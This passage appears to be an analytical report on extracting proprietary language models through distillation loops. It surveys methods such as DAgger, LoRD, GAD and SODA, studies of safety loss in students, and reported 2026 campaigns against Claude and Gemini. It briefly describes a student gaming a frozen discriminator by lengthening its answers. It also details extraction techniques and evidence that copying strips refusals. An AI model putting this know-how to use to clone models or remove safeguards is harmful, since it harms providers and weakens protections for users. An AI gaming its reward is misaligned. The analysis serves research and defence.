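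Errors can also shape later prompts. In English law, an acceptance sent by post normally takes effect when the buyer posts it. Suppose the teacher wrongly says that it takes effect on arrival. The student learns this and asks whether the seller can withdraw the offer while the letter is in the post, "since there is no contract yet". The teacher may correct the premise, or accept it and give a second wrong answer.

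How far such errors spread depends on how often the teacher accepts a false premise. As another illustration, let e be the teacher's normal error rate, b the share of new prompts that build on an answer from the previous round, and h the error rate when that earlier answer was wrong. If w(t) is the share of wrong answers in round t, then

w(t+1) = e + b·(h − e)·w(t).

Suppose the teacher answers 5% of prompts wrongly when they contain no false premise (e), half of the prompts build on an earlier answer (b), and the teacher accepts 60% of false premises (h). The share of wrong answers then rises from 5% to 6.4% in the next round and levels off at 6.9%. If every prompt builds on an earlier answer, it levels off at about 11%. Even then, the teacher's fresh answers keep errors from taking over unless it accepts nearly every false premise. LLM2LLM avoids carrying errors forward by writing new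 prompts only from trusted seeds.

Badly posed questions are harder to remove. "Can the buyer cancel?" has no definite answer without the facts, but a teacher may answer it anyway, perhaps by assuming some facts. The student learns the assumption along with the answer. Its loss on such questions may also stay high however long it trains, so a rule that selects the questions with the highest loss could keep choosing them. Teachers write weak questions too. In Game of 24, Kessler and colleagues' student did slightly worse when the teacher wrote and answered new questions than when it only answered the seed questions.

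One defence is to set an upper limit on uncertainty. KITE samples several answers from the student and measures how many different meanings they have, giving more weight to answers the student finds likely. It then selects questions with mid-range scores, on the assumption that the lowest scores indicate questions the student finds easy or gets confidently wrong, and the highest, questions far beyond its ability. R-Zero's filter also removes both extremes. Without it, the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69. That drop cannot be attributed to badly posed questions alone, because the filter also removes problems that are too easy.

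### Diminishing returns

R-Zero's first round added 5.5 points, and the next two together added about one. Loops with a fixed teacher can level off early too. In computer science, Li and colleagues found that training on the answers to MapSteal's 46 starting questions raised the student's score by 5.6 points, but expanding the collection to 500 answers then lowered the score by 0.6. In biology, a student trained on 2,000 answers scored only 0.56 points higher than one trained on the answers to the 42 starting questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

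A plausible explanation is that the first answers teach the student how to respond, including the expected format and style of reasoning, and it needs to learn this only once. Later answers mostly add individual facts, and any one fact is unlikely to appear in a particular test. Saturated coverage is an unlikely explanation, since a few dozen questions cannot have exhausted computer science or biology.

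Measures of the prompts themselves do not predict the gains well. Li and colleagues calculated a novelty score from how much each question differed in meaning from the earlier ones. Chemistry and law had the same score, 0.257, but the extra answers raised the student's result by 1.0 point in chemistry and lowered it in law. Medicine also gained, though its novelty score was only 0.179. Moving further from the starting questions did not help either. When MapSteal started from one medical question instead of 35, the average question was 5.3 steps from its starting point instead of 1.9, and the teacher's answers cost 24% more, but the student scored slightly lower.

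A copier would have to test the student after each round to know whether the loop was still working, and the result can depend on the tests chosen. Training a nine-billion-parameter student on MapSteal's extra chemistry answers raised its average score by 1.8 points on one group of tests and lowered it by 0.8 points on another.

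## Asking the teacher about the student's own answers

Errors can also compound within a single answer. During training, the student predicts each token of the teacher's answer from the tokens the teacher wrote before it. When the student writes alone, it continues from its own text instead, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Suppose the contract-law student begins an answer about a late delivery by stating that the buyer can never claim damages unless the contract fixed a date. The teacher would not have written this, so no training example shows how to recover from it, and the student may base the rest of its answer on the mistake.

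### How one slip leads to others

The problem is familiar from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, such as a person steering a car. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound so that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, an algorithm that can reduce this growth.

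Let T now be the number of steps in the task, rather than the teacher, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If ε is the learner's average error rate in the situations that the expert reaches, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε.

Each of the T steps may contain a slip, and a slip may spoil up to T steps. If ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, the limit is

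uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

The table gives the number of mistakes for ε = 0.01. The two middle rows are exact averages for simple cases, and the second of these comes from an example that Ross and colleagues cite.

| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
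|---|---|---|
| Limit T²ε | 1 | 100 |
| Every step after a slip is wrong | 0.5 | 37 |
| As above, but a second slip cancels the first | 0.5 | 29 |
| Limit uTε, with u = 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

With 100 steps, the first limit allows a mistake at every step, so it guarantees nothing. In the middle rows, which are more informative, a task ten times as long produces roughly 55 to 70 times as many mistakes.

DAgger first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task, the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. This is close to the extraction loop, except that the new inputs are situations within a task instead of new prompts. The guarantee requires roughly T rounds, a learner that can fit all the collected data, and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

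The contrast between 100 mistakes and one also assumes that the learner can reach a 1% error rate in its own situations and that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. The 1% rate is harder to reach in the learner's own situations because they include the confusing ones its mistakes create. And u is small only if the expert can recover. In the worst case, u grows with T and the advantage disappears. This is a concern for language models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a study of mathematical reasoning in which a teacher continued a student's partial solutions and became less accurate as those partial solutions got longer.

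*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the quadratic worst case to language models that learn from a teacher's reasoning. But learning only from the expert's path does not always lead to quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the −log p loss that language models use. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can match the expert exactly. The chance that the learner ever strays then depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. Since the penalty for straying is at most T, the expected penalty grows only in proportion to T. Under these assumptions, consulting the expert during the learner's attempts brings no general improvement.

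A chatbot that samples its answers does not always act the same way, and Foster and colleagues found that for such experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. In their small experiments with language generation, the learner's performance mostly did not depend on length, though this was less clear than in their other tests. Exposure bias is therefore a plausible weakness of plain imitation, but the T² formula does not predict how large it will be for a given student.

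### What the teacher can contribute as text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers, with guidance from the teacher. This is straightforward if the copier can see the teacher's token probabilities, because the probability the teacher gives each token in the student's answer shows whether to make that token more or less likely. Commercial services often return only text, so researchers have looked for ways to get similar guidance from the text.

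The most direct substitute for DAgger is to send the teacher the student's partial answer and ask it to continue. The teacher can also comment on a complete answer. In *EvoOPD* (2026), it returns a diagnosis and corrections, though some kinds of feedback were much more useful for training than others. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lets the student consult a stronger model during long tasks. A copy of the student then reads a successful attempt that used this advice, and the copy's token probabilities guide the student's training on unaided attempts. The copier owns both the student and its copy, so this works even if the stronger model's probabilities are hidden.

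Asking the teacher for comments and advice uses up the query budget quickly. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) criticizes OVD, a method that repeatedly asks the teacher to score the student's attempts, for this reason. Comparing each attempt with the teacher's existing answer to the same prompt takes fewer queries. The loop then stores each prompt with the teacher's answer and the student's attempt. *Lion* used such comparisons to decide which prompts to write next, but here they train the student directly.

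### Three ways to use the comparison

*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, an extraction method called LoRD. The student writes two answers to a prompt. After some training, LoRD treats the answer whose probability has risen more as closer to the teacher's. Further training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. If neither the preferred answer's probability nor its rise is high enough, the teacher's answer replaces it. A second term in the loss also keeps pulling the student towards the teacher.

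The teacher was GPT-3.5-turbo and the student was Llama-3-8B. With 64 queries, the student's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, rose from 62.2% to 76.0% with plain imitation and to 78.5% with LoRD. The teacher scored 82.8%. On some other tasks, such as summarisation, the two methods did equally well.

Liang and colleagues also argue that LoRD needs far fewer queries because its student explores possible answers itself, whereas plain imitation would have to cover every possible answer to every possible prompt. This argument does not establish a practical saving, since no copier tries to cover all possible text. In the main comparisons, LoRD made somewhat better use of the same number of queries.

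GAD, or generative adversarial distillation, trains a separate model to make the comparison. Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score D. For a teacher answer y_T and a student answer y_S, its loss is

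−log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.20 if the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 0.5, and 1.70 if the scores are swapped, so the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers higher. Meanwhile, the student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average scores more likely.

The student first trains for one epoch (a full pass through the data) by ordinary imitation, then for two epochs in this contest. It writes about 3.2 million answers in those two epochs, so asking the teacher to score each one would have taken 16 times as many calls as collecting the original answers. The discriminator must keep learning too, because when Ye and colleagues froze it, the student's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps, which raised their scores without making them more like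 the teacher's.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, removed the discriminator. Before any training, the student answers every prompt once. After a short period of imitation, the student trains to prefer the teacher's answers to these stored ones, using a standard method called direct preference optimization. If q is the current student's probability for an answer and q_w its probability after the imitation stage, the loss is

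−log σ( β·[ log(q(y_T)/q_w(y_T)) − log(q(y_S)/q_w(y_S)) ] ),

where β controls how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. The formula resembles the discriminator's loss, but the student's own probabilities take the place of the scores. With a seven-billion-parameter student and eight processors, SODA took about 4 hours and GAD about 40. SODA also used 27% less memory.

### How much the student gains

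GPT-4o judged the students by comparing their answers with its own, so a score of 50 means equal quality. These are the scores on held-out prompts from the same chatbot conversations, where GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7:

| Student | Before training | Plain imitation | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not reported |
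| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Across this test and three others, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons. Chen and colleagues took the GAD scores from the original paper instead of rerunning GAD, so differences of less than a point mean little.

Two students scored slightly higher than their teacher, but this does not mean that they had copied it, because the judge rated the quality of their answers rather than how closely they matched the teacher's. With the largest student, plain imitation reproduced more of the teacher's phrases than GAD did, yet scored lower. GAD's answers were also much longer, averaging 439 tokens for the largest student against 329 for the teacher, and automated judges often favour length. In almost all comparisons, however, human reviewers preferred GAD's answers more than half the time, which suggests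 that the improvement was not only an effect of the automated judge.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) retested GAD with three other judges. Its average lead over plain imitation ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points for a Qwen student and from 1.1 to 2.4 points for a Llama student. They improved GAD by taking half of the discriminator's examples from earlier versions of the student. A discriminator trained only on the latest answers can lose the ability to detect a mistake that the student has temporarily stopped making. Keeping older examples added another 1.0 to 2.0 points and required no new answers from the teacher.

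SODA provides more direct evidence about which student answers help. Replacing the smaller Qwen student's stored answers with a Llama model's lowered the score from 49.2 to 48.0, and replacing them with deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o mini lowered it to 47.7. The comparison therefore works better with the student's own mistakes than with bad answers in general. Collecting new answers from the student during training also lowered the score, to 48.5 when Chen and colleagues did so after 100 steps and to 47.8 after 200. They think the improved student's answers were too close in quality to the teacher's, so training penalised answers that were no longer clearly worse. For the same reason, they expect SODA to work less well with students of about 72 billion parameters or more.

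This result is difficult to explain by exposure bias alone, since fresh attempts should show the situations the student currently reaches. SODA may work mostly by suppressing the original student's habits. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's next step in each situation, which neither SODA nor GAD supplies. Both compare whole answers, so if a student's answer goes wrong in its third sentence, the comparison does not show how to continue from there.

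### Prompts that nobody asks

Repeated attempts at a prompt can lead the student to new partial answers, but they don't cover more prompts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that LoRD "makes no improvements to query samples". GAD and SODA also use a fixed set of prompts. *MapSteal* treats using collected answers and finding new things to ask as separate problems, and counts GAD and LoRD among the solutions to the first.

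Better training can still improve answers to prompts outside the collection. On Dolly, a separate set of instructions, plain imitation lowered the 7B Qwen student's score from 47.6 to 47.2, while GAD raised it to 48.5. But these were general requests, and a student can apply a better way of answering to them more easily than it can supply a specific fact it has never seen.

A copier could combine the two approaches by writing new prompts each round and comparing the student's attempts with the teacher's answers. SODA would be fairly easy to adapt, because the copier still has the original student and can have it answer each new prompt without using the query budget. With GAD, the discriminator would also have to learn to judge answers on each new subject. The published tests of GAD, SODA and LoRD do not cover this combination, so it is unclear whether their gains would add to those from better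 prompts.

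## How much of the teacher the loop can reach

Even a well-run loop may leave the student weaker than its teacher, but experiments suggest that the limits depend heavily on what the student starts with and how much data the copier collects. Three arguments for a ceiling are each partly true. A student cannot generate prompts about a subject it does not represent, so part of the teacher stays out of reach (R, in the coverage model above, is the share within reach). The student's size limits how much it can learn from the answers it collects. And an answer shows only the result of a skill, so a student can train on many results without acquiring the skill itself.

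### Subjects the student would not raise

In principle, a language model can write any prompt, because it gives every possible text some probability. In practice, the number of attempts matters. If the contract-law student raises a certain subject in one prompt out of 100,000, the chance that it does so at least once in N prompts is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N.

The chance that the loop reaches the subject is 0.5% with 500 prompts and 63% with 100,000. Several of the GPT-4.1 experiments had a budget of 500 queries, and a loop of that size would almost certainly miss the subject.

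The teacher's answers can improve these odds, since QEDKS and MapSteal both turn topics from those answers into new questions. But the answers mostly mention neighbouring subjects. A loop that starts with contracts might reach insurance and shipping, but it probably won't reveal how well the teacher translates poetry. It will also miss most behaviour that appears only after one particular phrase.

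The other reply to the argument is that pretraining has already given the student some knowledge of most subjects. Two studies of classifiers help show how much difference this makes.

### What the copier has at the start

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave student models different shares of their teachers' training data. One teacher classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and another judged whether one sentence follows from another. With 10% of the training images and no other queries, the student reached 79.21% accuracy. With half of the images it reached 92.09%, compared with the teacher's 95.54%. On the sentence task, students with the same shares reached 77.85% and 81.94%, compared with the teacher's 83.64%.

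The researchers then added queries from other sources, such as random noise, unrelated photographs and Wikipedia sentences. On CIFAR-10, these queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for a copier with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for a copier with half of them. When the researchers changed the teachers to give false but consistent answers to unfamiliar inputs, the added queries helped much less and sometimes did harm.

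Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to data like the teacher's matters more than the policy for choosing queries. But their main experiments vary where the queries come from, so they do not show that such a policy is useless once the copier has a good pool of prompts.

They also found that students learned about equally well from the teacher's answers and from the true labels, so the teacher provided little beyond labels. They estimate that people could label all of CIFAR-10 for $2,000 to $2,400, so the 20 million queries that DFME used would be worthwhile only if each cost less than $0.00012. This argument is weaker for language models, because a lawyer's written answer costs far more than the label "cat" and contains much more to learn from.

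In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) re-examined these factors with three CIFAR-10 teachers and 180 students for each. The teachers returned only their top class, and no student used more than 45,000 queries. The copier without real images used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make its queries. The table shows the fidelity of one type of student to a teacher with 93.61% accuracy.

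| Images sent to the teacher | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's training images | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
| A similar collection of photographs | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Generated images, chosen at random | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |
| Generated images, chosen by active learning | 68.24% | 78.55% | not applicable |

With 10,000 generated images and active learning, students matched more than 75% of each of the three teachers' answers. A fairly good copy therefore does not require millions of queries, although the best data-free copies, such as DisGUIDE's, did require that many.

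The result also supports Shafran and colleagues' view of data. At 10,000 queries, replacing the randomly chosen generated images with the teacher's training images added almost 18 points, while active learning added about five. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, active learning sometimes lowered fidelity, perhaps because the student had learned too little to rank the images well.

The copier also started with prior knowledge. Stable Diffusion had learned from real photographs, and the student in the table had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. With 10,000 randomly chosen generated images, the pretrained student reached 73.40% fidelity, while a smaller student without this pretraining reached only 43.49%. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. A copier needs prior knowledge of the teacher's subject, but public models can supply much of it. A pretrained language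 model can both write the questions and learn from the answers, which gives the text loop a considerable advantage over the early image loops.

### Size, and the teacher's mistakes

A larger student does not always copy the teacher better. With 1,000 of the teacher's training images, Oliynyk and colleagues' smaller pretrained network reached 82.50% fidelity and the larger one 78.74%. With 45,000 images, the two were almost equal, at 93.40% and 93.50%. The researchers recommend choosing a student to suit the data instead of matching the teacher's size. But sorting small photographs into ten classes does not require a very large network, so size could matter much more when the teacher is a general chatbot.

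The larger student was also more accurate than its teacher, at 96.67% against 93.61%. This made it a less faithful copy, because it reproduced 98.4% of the teacher's correct answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones. ImageNet pretraining, which this teacher did not have, probably helped the student avoid many of the teacher's mistakes.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the teacher's accuracy limits the student's fidelity. This seems to be a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their students matched 91.95% of its teacher's answers, while the teacher's accuracy was 91.76%.

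### Style without ability

Early attempts to copy chatbots suggested a much lower limit. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained students with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, much of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the training did not improve the students' scores on tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes lowered them.

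The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used one 13% of the time, the student with the most data did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. Confident, well-organised answers could easily mislead a reviewer who did not know the subject.

Narrower training worked much better. Starting from ten seed examples, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test, and the students scored as follows:

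| Student | Before training | Broad conversations | Similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The similar questions closed seven points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. Part of this gain may come from learning the expected format, because the seeds came from the same dataset as the test. Even so, the contrast with the broad conversations shows how much it matters to cover the tested subject.

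Gudibande and colleagues argued that a small amount of training mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that better base models would help more than further imitation. They did not test active learning, which they noted might make imitation more effective. Their result is therefore good evidence against cheap, broad copying with 2023 models, but weaker evidence about a loop that looks for gaps.

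### Reasoning and agent skills

Later student models learned from answers that included long reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training helps students solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they can already solve. They gave each student 256 attempts at every problem. A student that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, so failing every time suggests that the problem is practically beyond it.

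One student with 1.5 billion parameters had trained on 800,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It solved 70.0% of the 30 competition problems in AIME25 at least once, compared with 56.7% for the base model. The difference is only four problems, but the base model solved no more problems when it had 512 attempts. This revises the 2023 conclusion, because the student gained some ability as well as the teacher's style.

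Kim and colleagues also trained a student of their own on a stronger model's correct answers, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once. The student's accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but when given many attempts, it solved no more problems than the base model. The base model had solved 18 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues' student never solved seven of these, and the DeepSeek student never solved two.

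They conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it adds new knowledge. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because the DeepSeek student had a different teacher and at least 26 times as many answers. It still suggests a risk that loops that favor prompts of medium difficulty, as KITE does, might make the student more reliable without extending what it can solve.

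Many commercial services hide the teacher's full reasoning, which can slow the copying of its reasoning skill without preventing it. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), training on full reasoning works much better than training on final answers alone, but students can still recover some of the skill from answers and brief summaries.

There is less direct evidence about agent skills, such as using tools to complete a long task. In the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, researcher Nathan Lambert argues that distillation helps a lot with some abilities and little with others, and that some teachers' outputs make students worse. He considered Claude's outputs especially useful for teaching agent behaviour at the time. But the strongest models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a student must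 learn from its own attempts.

Training sets have also grown. Lambert mentions one of 20 billion tokens for the open model Olmo 3, more than 100 times the largest set in *The False Promise*. Broad copying that was impractical in 2023 may therefore be feasible for a large organisation. In a 2026 advisory about Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI assert that such distillation greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. Neither Lambert's judgement nor this assertion measures how much agent skill a student gains.

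### Whether refusals and other safeguards transfer

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* asserts that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". This is plausible because prompts about a subject like contract law rarely get a refusal, and a filter that discards short apologies, like the one in *WizardLM*, removes some of the refusals that do occur. Providers may also block harmful requests with separate filters, and a student cannot learn their rules from harmless answers.

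The experimental evidence is more mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT data, and learned to decline some requests the way ChatGPT did. The training data covered a wide range of ordinary conversations, so it probably included more refusals than a loop on a narrow subject would collect.

Harmless training data can also weaken safeguards that the student already has. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into smaller ones that already refused many harmful requests. On one safety test, a three-billion-parameter Llama student complied with 12.2% of harmful requests before training and 39.8% afterwards. The rate rose only to 29.8% when the training examples left out the chat template's markers. Students from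 two other model families also became less safe on most tests. The method used the teacher's token probabilities, so the results may not carry over exactly to training on text alone. Ordinary training on the dataset's own answers also raised the Llama student's rate, to 22.5%, so the teacher cannot be the only cause.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) ran a test closer to extraction, using only a medical teacher's text. The student gave unsafe replies to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the base model. This is weak evidence about accurate copies, because the test had only 50 prompts and, on one measure, the base model's ordinary answers resembled the teacher's more than the student's did.

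Even deliberate attempts to transfer safeguards can fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's safe responses became less safe. It suggests that distillation may have magnified small flaws in the teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), by contrast, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned safer behaviour without picking up this habit. Its developers controlled both models and were training for safety, so the result is weak evidence of what an extraction loop would transfer by accident.

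A student can pick up some of its teacher's attitude to harm from answers that never mention harm. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained students built on different base models on these answers, then tested them on workplace decisions in which reaching a goal risked harm.

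| Model | Avoided harm, harm-accepting version | Avoided harm, harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (student) | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (student) | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The gap between the two versions was 27.7 points for one student and 23.5 for the other. Much of the gap came from about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gaps to 19.6 and 9.5 points. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one student showed little difference.

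Tang and Yen found no consistent transfer on two tests of refusal. But their Qwen teachers hardly differed on these tests, complying with 5.5% and 5.0% of harmful requests on one of them, so a student had almost no difference to learn. Testing whether refusals transfer through ordinary answers would require teachers that refuse at clearly different rates.

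## What is known about real extraction campaigns

In a laboratory test of extraction, the researchers know what wrote each prompt. In a real campaign, the provider sees the prompts and its own answers, but it usually has to infer what produced the prompts and what happened to the answers. In 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies all reported large-scale extraction, and most of the accusations were against Chinese AI companies. These disclosures do not seem to document a student writing prompts for its teacher. The closest is a practice Anthropic reported in September, in which companies gave its Claude models conversations between users and the companies' own models.

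### The February disclosures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Gemini, Google's main model. Google's analysts inferred from the wide range of tasks in the prompts that someone was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. They did not name who was behind the campaign, but they attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

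The wide range of the questions does little to show how they were produced. A student model could have written them, but the copier could also have translated a public dataset. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) also cautions that Google was assessing threats to its own products, in a report that presents the company as both victim and hero.

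Eleven days after Google, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused mainly on coding, tool use and the reasoning needed for long tasks.

Many of the prompts followed templates. Anthropic published an approximation of one, in which the user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for conclusions based on real data, with complete reasoning. A single such prompt looks harmless, but Anthropic argues that tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a campaign. The repetition is good evidence of automation but not of a student model's involvement, because a simple program can fill in a template, as in QEDKS, and Anthropic did not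 report what produced the variations.

DeepSeek used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grading prompt has to contain the answer being graded, so if DeepSeek's own model wrote those answers, the student wrote part of each prompt, though not the question. Anthropic did not identify the model that wrote the answers. In the Interconnects article, Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that Claude was grading a student during a live training run, because the access to Claude was too scattered.

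Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax could therefore redirect its prompts quickly, but it was responding to a change in the teacher. Anthropic did not report prompts changing in response to changes in the student, as they would in a student-driven loop.

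### The US agencies' advisory

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The teachers included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek allegedly copied skills including legal work, creative writing and agent functions. The agencies' summary and their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot don't describe how the companies wrote their prompts.

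Some public accounts of extraction campaigns are too vague to show whether the attackers used the loop. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies warned about "using simpler AI models to query more advanced American ones". This sounds like the loop, but it may just be a loose description of ordinary distillation. In testimony to a US House committee, Yusuf Mahmood quoted a February memo in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", which could include a loop or could collect, filter and train only once.

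Some details in the advisory also fit poorly with other information. The agencies state that DeepSeek copied several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them to train later versions of V3, but the dates given cannot all be right. The agencies also state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published the same month, names only the Opus models.

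### Conversations with other companies' models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives the most detail about where prompts came from. These are its figures for the five companies with an exchange count:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Reported source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | not stated |
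| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | partly its customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | partly its customers' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | largely outputs already collected, sent for cleaning |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | saved conversations with its MiMo models |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on the results. The student model's role varied from case to case.

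Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and returned Claude's answers instead of answers from their own models. The companies also saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Customers wrote these prompts, and the student model did not answer them. DeepSeek selected requests from people using certain coding tools, whereas the published loops select prompts based on the student's errors or uncertainty.

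Xiaomi's practice is closer to the loop. Its MiMo models answered customers' requests, and Xiaomi saved the requests and responses and later replayed these sessions through Claude. It used Claude's output for both imitation training and reinforcement learning.

Suppose a customer asks the contract-law student about a late delivery. The student replies that the buyer can never claim damages, and the customer objects that the contract contains a penalty clause. If the copier sends the whole conversation to the teacher, the student has influenced the prompt both by writing its reply and by provoking the customer's objection. The teacher then has to answer in a situation that the student's mistake helped to create, so this is on-policy data, much like what DAgger passes to its expert. If the copier sends only the customer's first question, the student contributes nothing to the prompt. Anthropic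 states that Xiaomi replayed whole sessions, but does not specify exactly what Claude received at each turn.

Even on the first reading, important parts of the loop are missing. People wrote the questions, and Anthropic does not report that Xiaomi chose sessions in which MiMo had done badly, or that it later sent Claude new conversations held by a retrained MiMo. A company that repeated the process with every new model would have a slow version of the loop, with months between rounds and customers writing most of the prompts.

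Anthropic also suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect such conversations. The evidence is that most of the activity began as the trial was ending, but Xiaomi could also have run the trial for ordinary commercial reasons and decided afterwards to use the data.

The model that wrote some of the prompts in these campaigns was the teacher, not a student. Xiaomi had Claude generate both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. For computer security training, Zhipu's researchers built challenges from public records of software vulnerabilities, had another American company's model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. SenseTime's training data included other people's conversations with Claude.

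Some of these companies also used Claude for their engineering, so Anthropic could see more than their prompts. SenseTime, for example, used it to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If student-written prompts were common, Anthropic would have had some chance of noticing them. Their absence from what it published is only weak evidence that they are rare, since Anthropic published a small sample of the techniques it found and had little reason to focus on which model wrote a question.

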